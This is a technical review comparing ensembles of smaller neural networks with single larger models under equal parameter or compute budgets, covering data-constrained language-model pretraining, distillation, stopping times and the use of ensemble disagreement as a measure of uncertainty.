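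That change can help. On CIFAR-10, Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 networks of 64 channels each and beat their best single network with about a twentieth of its parameters in total. Lobacheva and colleagues found that, in ensembles with a fixed number of networks, the loss rose once the networks became large enough. They suspected too little regularisation, because the effect was stronger without any.

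### Evidence against a general advantage

Longer training can reduce the advantage of several smaller networks over one large one. Deng and Shi trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, at budgets up to about 10 million parameters, and compared one network with two networks of half the size. With 200 passes through the data for the ResNet and 1,000 for the transformer, the pair had the lower test error at every budget. When they trained five times longer, the pair's advantage shrank and disappeared at small budgets, but remained at the standard size. They found the same pattern on a gaze-estimation task. They attribute the smaller advantage to lower variance between runs after long training.

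Their random-feature theory places the advantage mostly at small budgets, so it does not fit well with the advantage that remains at the standard size. The square-root rate may explain this. Large networks lose little accuracy when they shrink and still have variance to remove, whereas small networks lose a lot of accuracy when they shrink further.

Other experiments favour single networks. Deng and Shi cite Webb and colleagues (2020), who found that one large model beat an ensemble at various parameter budgets. Ruben and colleagues cite Vyas and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembling feature-learning networks gives only small improvements compared with making them larger. The best choice depends on the budget, the data and the training recipe, so these results don't directly contradict Chirkova and colleagues.

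*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe and colleagues, 2022) compares ensembles with larger single models. According to Dern and colleagues, the paper found that the two agreed closely in their predictions, input by input, on both ordinary and shifted test data. One pairing was four ResNet-18s and a single ResNet-18 four times as wide. The wider network has about 16 times the parameters of a standard ResNet-18, or roughly four times the ensemble's total, so this pairing does not show which is better at equal size.

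Researchers disagree about whether ensembles cope better with shifted data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the conflicting findings. It cites Zhang and Bottou (2023), who found that an ensemble of small networks substantially outperformed a single larger one on shifted data, though the two did about equally well on ordinary test data. Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same after matching the number of training steps. Abe and colleagues had argued that an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data mostly follows from its accuracy on ordinary data. If so, two predictors that tie on ordinary data should also tie on shifted data, but they did not in the later comparisons.

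Increasing diversity among ensemble members does not reliably make several smaller models better than one large model at the same budget. Dern and colleagues cite several experiments, including work by Abe and colleagues from 2024, in which methods that increase diversity harmed ensembles of large networks.

On small data sets, splitting the budget among several models seems to work better than training one large model. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) compared ResNets using the same amount of computation instead of the same number of parameters. Extra depth generally did not help and extra width helped slightly, while ensembles of small networks gained the most, mainly from the first five members. For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that two models of 300 million parameters can outperform one of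 600 million, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive conditions under which splitting eventually becomes better as models grow.

### What a split offers besides lower loss

Independent members can train at the same time on separate machines without communicating. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) measures the time this saves for TabICLv2, a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the missing labels. Eight full-size copies, each trained for 27.5% of the usual number of steps, scored 1552 on a rating scale for classification, compared with 1575 for the official model, a difference within the margin of error. Training the copies in parallel would take about 0.37 times as long as training the official model, but together they use 2.2 times as many training steps and eight times as many parameters.

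Splitting the budget also makes the choice of penalty matter less. In Ruben and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with 8,192 examples, the single model had the lowest error at its best penalty, but ensembles stayed close to that error over a wider range of penalties. In the linear example above, the unpenalised pair came much closer to the best error than the unpenalised single model did. Splitting helps only when the penalty is too weak, because averaging over seeds cannot remove the bias that too strong a penalty causes.

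Chirkova and colleagues suggested that tuning a split as a whole could make it even stronger. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested joint tuning on image, graph, tabular and text classification. Using the ensemble's validation results to decide when to stop training gave clear benefits, as did rescaling the ensemble's overall confidence. Jointly tuning weight decay had mixed effects, mostly on how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies, so tuning it this way is unlikely to change many equal-budget comparisons of accuracy.

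## Language models: when several beat one larger model

Developers of language models may run out of text before they run out of computing power. Konwoo Kim and colleagues, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They asked how best to use unlimited compute on a fixed training set. Their results favour several models over one, provided that none of them is too small.

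### One corpus, many passes

Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text, passing through it several times. The usual rule for spending a limited amount of compute, from the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is about 20 tokens per parameter, but these models had only 0.14 to 1.3.

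They first used the usual weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much as a ridge penalty does. The models overfitted, so loss on held-out text eventually rose with further passes through the data, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss from this recipe was 3.75 nats per token.

They then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately at each size, changing one setting at a time until no single change helped. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, or 32 times the customary value. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed the curve

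loss = 3.43 + 0.05/p^1.02,

where p is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 3.51 at 600 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion. Its limit, 3.43, is their estimate for a single ever-larger model trained this way.

### Adding members instead of parameters

The ensembles used geometric pooling to combine models with different starting weights and data orders. As the number of members K grew, an ensemble's loss approached a limit, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly as 1/K. With 300-million-parameter members the limit was 3.34. Three such members, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated best for a single model of any size.

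As in Sollich and Krogh's linear models, the best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. Doubling the number of passes and halving the weight decay lowered the limit from 3.34 to 3.27 but raised a single member's loss from 3.57 to 3.71. The table applies the 1/K rule to these four figures.

| 300M members | Total parameters | Settings best for one model | Settings best for a large ensemble |
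|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 billion | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 0.6 billion | 3.46 | 3.49 |
| 3 | 0.9 billion | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 1.2 billion | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Unlimited | – | 3.34 | 3.27 |

The rule fits well: the measured loss of eight members with the second settings was 3.32.

Members of 150 million parameters were too small. However many of them one averages, the estimated loss stays above 3.43. A short calculation shows why members of that size should also lose at every finite budget. The single-model curve falls almost exactly as 1/p, so write a single model's loss as 3.43 + a/p, and let s be the amount by which an unlimited ensemble improves on its members. Then K members have loss 3.43 + a/p − (1 − 1/K)s, and one model with Kp parameters has loss 3.43 + a/(Kp). The ensemble wins when

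(1 − 1/K)s > (1 − 1/K)a/p,

which is s > a/p, whatever K is. This is also the condition for the ensemble's limit to lie below 3.43. At 300 million parameters s is 0.23 and a/p is 0.14, so the ensemble wins at every size. At 150 million the condition fails.

The loss approaches a limit as members are added, and that limit kept falling as the members grew beyond 300 million parameters. A second curve, fitted to the limits at the four sizes, levels off at a loss of 3.17 as both the number and the size of the members grow. Kim and colleagues estimate that the recipe with customary weight decay would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage at each amount.

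An ensemble of five 300-million-parameter models also did better on question answering, averaging 63.0% correct across three benchmarks of science and everyday physical reasoning, compared with 60.7% for one regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each average had a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

### What the gap between the limits implies

A single model's loss is the loss of a very large ensemble of such models plus the part that averaging removes. If that part vanished as models grew, a very large single model would perform as well as a large ensemble of them, and the limits 3.43 and 3.17 would be equal.

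The different settings do not explain the gap. No single model can reach a loss below 3.43 under any settings, so one very large model with the ensemble's settings can't either. An ensemble of such models reaches 3.17, so averaging must lower their loss by at least 0.26 nats, however large they are. Ruben and colleagues proved that such a gap cannot occur for random features, where a single large model with a tuned penalty does at least as well as any way of splitting it into an ensemble.

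The argument depends on the two limits, and both are extrapolations. The single-model curve has three constants fitted to four sizes. Refitting it with two other seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but new seeds do not test whether the curve has the right shape. The Chinchilla paper found that loss falls with size to the power −0.34, much more slowly than in this fit. A curve with that exponent through the fitted values at 300 million and 1.4 billion parameters would level off near 3.27. It would miss the value at 150 million by about 0.09 nats, ten times the standard deviation between runs, so the measured sizes favour the faster curve. They cannot show whether the loss keeps following the faster curve beyond 1.4 billion.

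Kim and colleagues noticed late that software presets had accidentally given the largest model 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model has 24. A deeper model of the same size might have done better and lowered the 3.43.

Another difference is that each single model got a full search, while the ensembles mostly used the rule of doubling the passes and halving the weight decay. A fuller search could only have lowered the 3.17, so this difference works against the ensembles. But the 3.17 depends on two extrapolations, first to unlimited members and then to unlimited size, and the checks on seeds did not cover the second. Kim and colleagues call the limits rough estimates.

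A more basic problem is that a slow decline looks like a constant over a short range. Suppose the part that averaging removes falls as p^(−0.1). It would shrink by only a fifth over the ninefold range from the smallest model to the largest, and most of the remainder would be included in the fitted curve's limit. The gap is therefore good evidence that optimisation variance is still large at 1.4 billion parameters and shrinks slowly, but weak evidence that it never vanishes.

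### Moving the gain into one model

A single network can do better than 3.43, the estimated limit for ever-larger ordinary models. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of that size on nine parts generated text to one part original text. This student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size and 3.32 for the ensemble, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters. A network of 300 million parameters can evidently represent most of what the ensemble predicts, but ordinary training on 200 million tokens does not find weights that do so.

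Not all of the student's gain comes from averaging. With a single model as teacher, whose loss was 3.71, the student still reached 3.43, which is two thirds of the improvement. The student also needed the original text in its training data, since one trained only on the single teacher's output had a loss of 4.07.

Averaging the members' weights is a way to get one model with less compute, but it works only when the members start from the same pretrained model. Kim and colleagues continued training copies of Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Across three mathematics benchmarks, one copy scored 35.8% on average, an ensemble of eight scored 40.6%, and a single model made by averaging the eight copies' weights scored 41.3%. Averaging the weights of models trained from scratch gave nearly random answers.

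### When to stop training

Training repeatedly on the same text improves a model's fit to it but eventually raises the model's loss on new text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out how averaging changes the best time to stop training. Their theory covers random-feature models trained on the same examples in the same order on every pass.

The analysis starts from the error formula for an ensemble of K members, leaving out the noise. Let A be one member's expected squared error, and let B be the part of it that all members share, which is the squared bias plus the sampling variance. The ensemble's error is then B + (A − B)/K. The new part is how A and B change with training time t.

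Yang, Miao and Bordelon solve the case at the interpolation threshold, p = n, with noiseless labels. Late in training, A grows in proportion to √t while B stays bounded. A single model must therefore stop early, but an ensemble of K models can train for longer because averaging divides A by K.

The best stopping time follows from balancing the two parts. Suppose B approaches its limit from above as J/√t and A grows as H√t. Above the limit, the ensemble's error is then about

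J/√t + H√t/K,

which is smallest at t = JK/H. Twice as many members should train for twice as long. The exact rule depends on how the target relates to the features, which the theory ranks from strong (large variance) to weak. The last two columns of the table show what to do with 100 times more compute when the data and the size of the members are fixed.

| Target's coefficients, from strong to weak features | Best training time | Increase in members | Increase in training time |
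|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink | Proportional to K | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Stay equal | Proportional to K^(2/3) | 16-fold | 6-fold |
| Grow | Levels off | 100-fold | None |

The growth is unlimited only at p = n and stops at other widths. The theory also has no ridge penalty, and a tuned penalty would remove much of the variance that makes a single model stop early. In one simulation, Yang, Miao and Bordelon compare adding members with widening a single model from p = n/2 to p = n, the width where a single unpenalised model performs worst. Adding members works better at large budgets.

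Their experiments with language models show the same pattern in milder form. A transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens of FineWeb (filtered web text), had its lowest validation loss after 9 to 14 passes through the data. Larger models reached their minimum sooner, after 6 passes at 680 million parameters compared with 21 at 11 million. In ensembles of up to 20 members trained on 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging removes was nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps (about six and a half passes), but had grown about tenfold by the fortieth pass.

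Averaging K models also moved the best stopping point later, roughly as K^0.27 for K up to four. The best stopping point for four models is therefore about 45% later than for one. The theory's exponents are 1, ⅔ or 0 depending on the target, so it matches the direction of the change but not its size.

### Four models against one of twice the width

When trained on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, which has four times the parameters. Both had a budget of 40 passes. Across six member sizes, ensembles of four beat the corresponding wider or deeper model by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

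The sizes do not match exactly, because Yang, Miao and Bordelon's parameter counts exclude the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. With these included, the four models have about 650 million parameters and the wider model about 490 million. But by their fitted law, a third more parameters would lower a single model's loss by only about 0.02 nats, so the mismatch explains little of the 0.16.

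The training recipe matters more. All of these models had zero weight decay and a constant learning rate. Kim and colleagues had found that larger models hardly improve on a small corpus without strong weight decay, so the wide model was a weak baseline. With tuned weight decay, judging by the figures for 300-million-parameter models, an ensemble of four beats a single model with the same total parameter count by about 0.07 to 0.09 nats. That is roughly half the advantage on FineWeb, though the corpora and model sizes differ.

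### How fast disagreement shrinks with size

The models in these two studies reused a small corpus many times. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread, which is the gain from geometric pooling, mostly in models trained on far more text than they have parameters. They used their own byte-level models and several open families, including Pythia, DataDecide, Delphi and Qwen. Most families provided models that differ only in the seed, but the Qwen ensembles paired models from two generations.

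Spread fell as p^(−γ), with γ between 0.12 and 0.20 for the open models and about 0.08 for the byte-level ones. At these rates, a model must be 32 to 5,800 times larger to halve the spread. Geiger and colleagues had estimated that optimisation variance in lazy networks falls as p^(−½), so a fourfold increase in size would halve it.

The loss itself fell faster, with exponents of 0.19 to 0.31 in the open families and 0.16 in the byte-level models, measured above an estimated floor that no model can beat. These exponents depend on the floor, which nobody knows exactly, but the spread exponents do not, because subtracting the ensemble's loss from the members' loss cancels the floor.

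### The crossover rule

If spread shrinks more slowly than the benefit of extra size, an ensemble must eventually overtake a larger model with the same total number of parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive the size at which this happens. Let a model with p parameters trained on n tokens have loss

L₀ + a p^(−α) + b n^(−α),

where L₀ is the floor. Pooling K such models lowers the loss by their spread, (1 − 1/K) c p^(−γ). Training one model with Kp parameters on the same tokens lowers the size term by a(1 − K^(−α)) p^(−α). The ensemble wins when the first reduction is larger, that is, when

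p^(α−γ) > a(1 − K^(−α)) / [c(1 − 1/K)].

If α is greater than γ, the left side grows without bound as p grows, so every fixed K has a crossover size.

For two members and α = 0.25, the condition is that the spread of an unlimited ensemble, c p^(−γ), exceeds 32% of the size term, a p^(−α). This threshold is low because doubling a model's size reduces the size term only slightly when α is small. With α = 1, as in Kim and colleagues' fit, the threshold is 100%, which is the condition s > a/p found above.

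A harder test for the ensemble lets the single model use more text at the same total training compute. With compute split optimally between parameters and tokens, the single model has √K times the parameters and √K times the tokens of a member. Both terms of its loss then fall, and the saving is 2a(1 − K^(−α/2)) p^(−α). In the example, this raises the requirement only from 32% to 33%. But the crossover size has 1/(α − γ) as an exponent, so if α − γ is 0.1, this change makes the crossover about 50% larger.

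The same power makes any numerical prediction sensitive to small errors. With α − γ = 0.1, an error of 10% in the ratio a/c changes the crossover size by a factor of 2.6. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimates range from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member for pairs of Pythia models on fixed data, and from 20 billion to 750 billion for DataDecide models at equal compute. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the floor. The rule also assumes that both power laws continue, but they cannot do so forever, because spread is part of the loss above the floor and cannot keep falling more slowly than that loss.

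### Most ensembles still lose

On ordinary web text, most of the pairs and triples that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss than the larger single model at the same budget, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialised text such as chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, the spread was sometimes several times higher than on web text, and many ensembles beat the single model.

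The result depends on which single model the ensemble is compared with. An ensemble of two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a loss 0.0056 nats per byte (about 0.026 nats per token) lower than a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same 29.5 billion tokens. But a 598-million-parameter model trained on 36.7 billion tokens with nearly the same compute matched the ensemble's loss. None of these models had finished a learning-rate schedule designed for its budget, so the comparison is only indicative.

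This result helps reconcile the two sets of findings. When fresh text is available, extra compute can be used to train a single model on more of it. Both Kim and colleagues and Yang, Miao and Bordelon ruled that option out by design.

### Why several models win on reused text

Reusing text seems to increase the disagreement between members. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' byte-level models, spread changed little with additional fresh text once a model had read about 25 bytes per parameter. In Yang, Miao and Bordelon's models, the amount that averaging removes grew tenfold with repeated passes. Comparing levels across models suggests the same, though only roughly, because the text and training recipes differ. A byte-level model of 170 million parameters had a spread equivalent to about 0.11 nats per token, while averaging removed 0.23 nats from Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter models,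 and 0.44 with more passes and less weight decay.

Too little regularisation accounts for part of the ensembles' advantage. It probably inflates the FineWeb result, since in theory an under-regularised model gains most from averaging. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' ensembles still did better after a search over weight decay at every size. That search did not include dropout, which they expected to help further, so a better-regularised single model might narrow the gap.

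Feature learning offers a different explanation, in which making one network larger cannot by itself replace training several independently. Kim and colleagues draw on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in which the data contain several features that would each identify most examples. A car, for instance, may be recognisable by its wheels or by its headlights. Suppose 80% of training photographs show both, 10% only the wheels and 10% only the headlights. A network that learns wheels first classifies 90% of them correctly and can memorise the rest. Its training error is then too small to make it learn much about headlights, so it fails on new photographs that show only those. Another seed may learn headlights first, and an ensemble of both networks recognises either kind of photograph. A larger network has room for both features, but its training error would become just as small before it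 learned the second.

The theory fits two of Kim and colleagues' observations. The first is that ten models trained jointly to reduce the error of their combined output beat a single model by only 0.02 nats, while ten independent 300-million-parameter models gain about 0.2. In a random-feature model, by contrast, fitting all the members' features jointly is at least as good as averaging separate fits once the penalty is tuned. Something about independent training therefore matters in real networks, though the joint run was an early experiment and may have needed its own regularisation. The second observation is that distillation works, which fits the theory because a teacher's output can pass on features that a student would not have learned from the original text. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret even distillation from a single teacher as a hidden ensemble of the teacher and the newly initialised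 student.

This indirect evidence shows that independently trained language models have errors that averaging can remove, but not that they learned different features. The explanations are also compatible, since repeated passes over a small corpus give a network more opportunity to memorise what its features do not explain.

### Other uses for spare compute

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied how much a single model can gain from repeated or paraphrased text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated how much fresh text each repeated token is worth. The total value of repetition levels off. By their fitted formula, for a 600-million-parameter model with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, repetition is worth at most about as much as adding four times the original amount of fresh text. For a 7-billion-parameter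 model with the same ratio, well beyond the sizes they trained, the limit is about one and a half times. Paraphrasing the corpus with a small language model was worth more than repetition for small models and less for large ones.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead adds a penalty for overfitting that depends on model size. At high compute, its fitted law favours larger models and fewer passes over the data. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' search, in which 16 passes were best for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies an extra training phase before the usual one, and describes it as competing with regularisation and ensembling for the same spare compute.

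Some ways of building an ensemble use compute more efficiently than training every member from scratch. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained heavily regularised models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. With a total of 256 passes over the data split among independent members, eight models trained for 32 passes each did better than sixteen trained for 16 each, so members need enough training before adding more of them helps.

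The paper's own method trains one or a few models and saves a copy every two passes. It raises the learning rate after each copy so that the next one moves away from it, and trains each new copy to imitate the one before. It then combines the copies using weights fitted on held-out text. This matched the eight independent models after about 56 passes instead of 256. With all 256 passes, it reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for the independent models.

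The result need not conflict with the finding that late branching destroys much of the spread. Imitation also improves the individual copies, and the fitted weights favour copies that complement each other, so the loss could be lower without greater disagreement. Independent starts still mattered at larger budgets. One starting point was best up to about 128 passes, two up to about 256 and three up to about 512.

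## What disagreement between members says about uncertainty

An ensemble gives several predictions for each input, and practitioners often treat the disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. They use it to choose which examples to label next, to detect inputs unlike the training data, or to decide when a person should check an answer.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true relationship and could be reduced by more data or a better model. In regression, each member usually predicts a mean and a variance for the outcome. The average of the predicted variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. In classification, the usual estimate is the entropy measure that Jain and Bates used. The intuition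 behind these estimates, as Dern and colleagues describe it, is that with unlimited data all members should converge to the same prediction, so disagreement suggests a region with too little data.

### What the members cannot disagree about

All members are trained on the same training set S, so the variance of their predictions at an input estimates Var_O(f | S), the optimisation variance for that training set. It does not include sampling variance or bias, because their effects on the prediction are the same for every member.

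In the temperature example, the true average was 10 degrees. If two members trained on the same data with different seeds both forecast 11, they agree perfectly but are still a degree too high.

Disagreement is an even poorer guide to the ensemble's error. In the earlier example with an optimisation variance of 0.04, an ensemble of ten members has an error of 0.054 above the noise. The members' disagreement is about 0.04, but averaging has removed most of this variance, which contributes only 0.004 to the ensemble's error.

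### Shared bias can look like noise

Jiménez and colleagues point out that a shared bias also distorts the estimate of the noise. Suppose a member predicts a mean f and a variance v, and training minimises the average of

½ log v + (y − f)²/(2v).

For a given forecast f, the best predicted variance v is the expected value of (y − f)², which is the noise variance plus the squared difference between f and the true mean. If the temperature has a variance of 1 around a mean of 10 and the member forecasts 12, the best v is 5. The ensemble's estimate of the noise then includes error that a better model would remove.

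One experiment trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at small inputs, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth at large inputs, where the noise is strong. Regularisation kept the networks from learning the oscillations. At small inputs, the ensemble's predictions were clearly wrong, but its members disagreed little and its noise estimate was too high.

Members of an ordinary ensemble share a training set, so their disagreement misses the variance that comes from sampling the data. To measure this variance, researchers trained ten networks on each of 20 training sets from the same source. The variance across these networks was larger than the disagreement in an ordinary ensemble of ten. It was also larger than the disagreement in ensembles trained on bootstrap resamples.

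*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) proposes nearly the same taxonomy as Jiménez and colleagues, separating training variability, data variability, model bias and the effect of applying a model outside its training domain. Training and data variability would vanish with unlimited data and ideal optimisation, but model bias would remain unless the model's assumptions changed. An ordinary ensemble measures only training variability.

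It is less clear how much the missing sampling variance matters. In Jain and Bates's four tasks, the variance from data, measured by reweighting a single data set, was smaller than the variance from seeds. Disagreement ranked test inputs in almost the same order as the seed variance did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. This holds only for small ensembles, because most of the gain from averaging comes from the first ten members.

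Jain and Bates also prove that resampling the data gives an asymptotically correct estimate of a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data determine the parameters. They acknowledge that both assumptions are tenuous for deep networks.

### Disagreement as sensitivity to model size

Dern and colleagues instead interpret disagreement as a measure of how much a member's prediction would change if the member were made infinitely wide. In over-parameterised random-feature models, the average prediction over seeds equals the infinitely wide model's prediction, exactly for Gaussian features and approximately for others. The variance over seeds is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

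The flaw in their equivalence proof hardly affects this interpretation. For non-Gaussian features, the expected squared change is the variance plus the square of the small gap between the two predictors. In the earlier one-example case with 100 features, the squared gap is about 0.3% of the variance.

With Gaussian features, the disagreement between members at an input x is proportional to r²(x), the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. The two therefore rank inputs in the same order, but the size of the disagreement also depends on the labels and on the number of features in each member. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 10,000 divides the disagreement by 100, while the posterior variance stays the same.

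With ReLU features, disagreement and posterior variance can even rank inputs differently. Dern and colleagues trained models with 200 ReLU features on six points and found that the two differed substantially across the input range. The Gaussian result requires that when a feature's test value is predicted linearly from its training values, the error is independent of those training values. This may not hold for a ReLU feature of a d-dimensional input, which depends on only d random numbers, so its values at the training inputs may determine its test value completely.

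We can add a second test input to the one-example case, setting each feature to 1 or −1 by an independent coin toss. The kernel between the training input and either test input is 0, so the posterior variance is 1 at both. But with 100 features, the ensemble variance is 0.0076 at the original test input and 0.0100 at the new one. Widening the members further does not close this gap, because both ensemble variances shrink as 1/p.

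Experiments on neural networks support the link to model size. According to Dern and colleagues, Abe and colleagues found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that ensemble variance correlates strongly with the expected improvement from a larger model. Abe and colleagues concluded that disagreement reflects sensitivity to model size more than a lack of data.

For squared error, this correlation is expected because the gain from averaging at any input equals the members' disagreement there. A larger model that predicts nearly what the ensemble predicts must therefore gain about as much at the same inputs. More data might also help at those inputs.

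### Estimating part of the missing variance

Training a new ensemble on each of many data sets would measure the sampling variance, but at great cost. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, propose a cheaper method that estimates the part due to noisy targets:

1. Train the members as usual, and save a copy of each after 70% of its training.
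2. Draw a new target for every training input from the mean and variance that the member predicts there.
3. Repeat the last 30% of training from the saved copy, using the new targets.

The average squared difference between the members and their retrained copies estimates the part of the variance that comes from the targets. Restarting from late in training should keep each copy near the same minimum of the training error, so that the difference comes from the targets rather than the seed.

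The variance of the ensemble's average is the target part plus the seed part divided by K. In a simulation based on concrete-strength data, this gives 6.0 + 6.5/5 = 7.3 for five members. The usual interval for an ordinary ensemble omits the target part and doesn't divide the seed part by K, so it uses a variance of about 5.2. The first error makes the variance too small and the second makes it too large, so the net error depends on K.

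To check the estimates, Sluijterman and colleagues trained 50 members on one simulated data set and 50 more networks, each on new targets. The two estimated parts should add up to the variance of the second group.

| Simulated data | Estimated target part | Estimated seed part | Sum of the two parts | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |
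| Energy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Boston housing | 0.91 | 1.52 | 2.43 | 2.44 |
| Concrete | 6.02 | 6.45 | 12.47 | 13.03 |

Sluijterman and colleagues describe the sum as within roughly 10% of the measured total. This holds for three data sets, but on kin8nm the sum is 22% too high. Subtracting the seed part from the measured total gives a stricter test of the new estimate. On kin8nm this leaves about 0.0010 for the target part, but the method gave 0.0016. The estimate may include some variance due to the seed, since networks that branch late can still diverge.

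In tests on 100 simulated versions of each of eight data sets, 80% confidence intervals from the new method had coverage closer to 80% than those from ordinary ensembles on seven of the eight. On the concrete data, the typical gap between actual and intended coverage at an input was 16 percentage points for the new method and 29 for ordinary ensembles.

On a larger protein-structure data set, the target part exceeded the seed part with fewer than 5,000 training examples and was still significant with many more. It shrank roughly as 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n that classical theory predicts.

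The method adds 30% to the computation needed for training and doubles the computation needed for each prediction. It redraws only the targets, so it misses the variance due to which inputs are in the training set. It also misses bias, which was large enough at some inputs to give the intervals low coverage. Sluijterman and colleagues discourage using such intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the assumptions behind them fail where training data are scarce.

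### Disagreement in larger models

Disagreement between ensemble members declines as the models get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) treats this decline as a failure of the measure rather than evidence that larger models are less uncertain, and calls it "epistemic uncertainty collapse". Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between the groups. As the groups grew from one member to twelve, the disagreement shrank and became slightly worse at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

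The 1/K rule predicts this result. The groups agree more, but the errors they share are as large as before.

Kirsch suspects that wide networks average internally in a similar way. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement fell with width while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. But the extraction procedure rewarded differences between the sub-networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement, and Kirsch presents the result only as consistent with internal averaging. In the MNIST experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, so disagreement can fall without becoming less useful for ranking inputs.

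*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. Disagreement fell slowly with size in vision transformers. In ResNets of 12 million to 60 million parameters, it was flat when dropout generated the varied predictions. It rose with IVON, a training method that learns a range of plausible weights. These size comparisons all measured variation around a single training run, which need not follow the same trend as the variance between networks trained independently from different seeds.

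Rosso and colleagues also varied the amount of data and generally found power laws, including for seed ensembles of five and ten networks on CIFAR-10. They concluded that typical data sets are too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. But disagreement rose with more data when they combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the training loss.

### The visible and invisible parts

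Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reply that such studies track only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. They start from the reducible loss, the amount by which a language model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor. Averaged over members, it splits exactly:

average member loss − floor = spread + (ensemble loss − floor).

The members' average loss exceeds the perfect predictor's by the spread between members plus the ensemble's own reducible loss. Only the spread is visible in their disagreement. For a very large ensemble of independent seeds pooled geometrically, the spread is the optimisation variance, and the reducible loss is the error that members share because of bias and the particular training set.

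They equate reducible loss with epistemic uncertainty only for calibrated models, those whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. They found little calibration error, since recalibrating 45 open models lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. But a perfectly calibrated model can still predict poorly, for example by ignoring the context and always predicting overall word frequencies. An ensemble of such models would show no disagreement, so disagreement would reveal none of its reducible loss.

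In the fits, the visible and invisible parts of the reducible loss both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster in all six series of models. The visible share therefore rises even though disagreement falls. This is compatible with Kirsch's results, which concern the absolute level of disagreement.

How fast the share rises depends on the estimate of the floor. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a central estimate of 0.317 nats per byte and a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Their calibration tests imply losses of about 0.89 nats per byte for the Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 0.49 for the one with 12 billion. By their fitted law, the spread falls by a factor of about 2.5 over that range of sizes. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of how the share grows:

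| Estimated floor | Reducible loss, 14 million | Reducible loss, 12 billion | Visible share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 0.317 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 0.334 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

A share of 20% in the smallest model would grow to between 22% and 28% in a model more than 800 times larger. The share would grow for every floor in the range, but only slightly at the low end.

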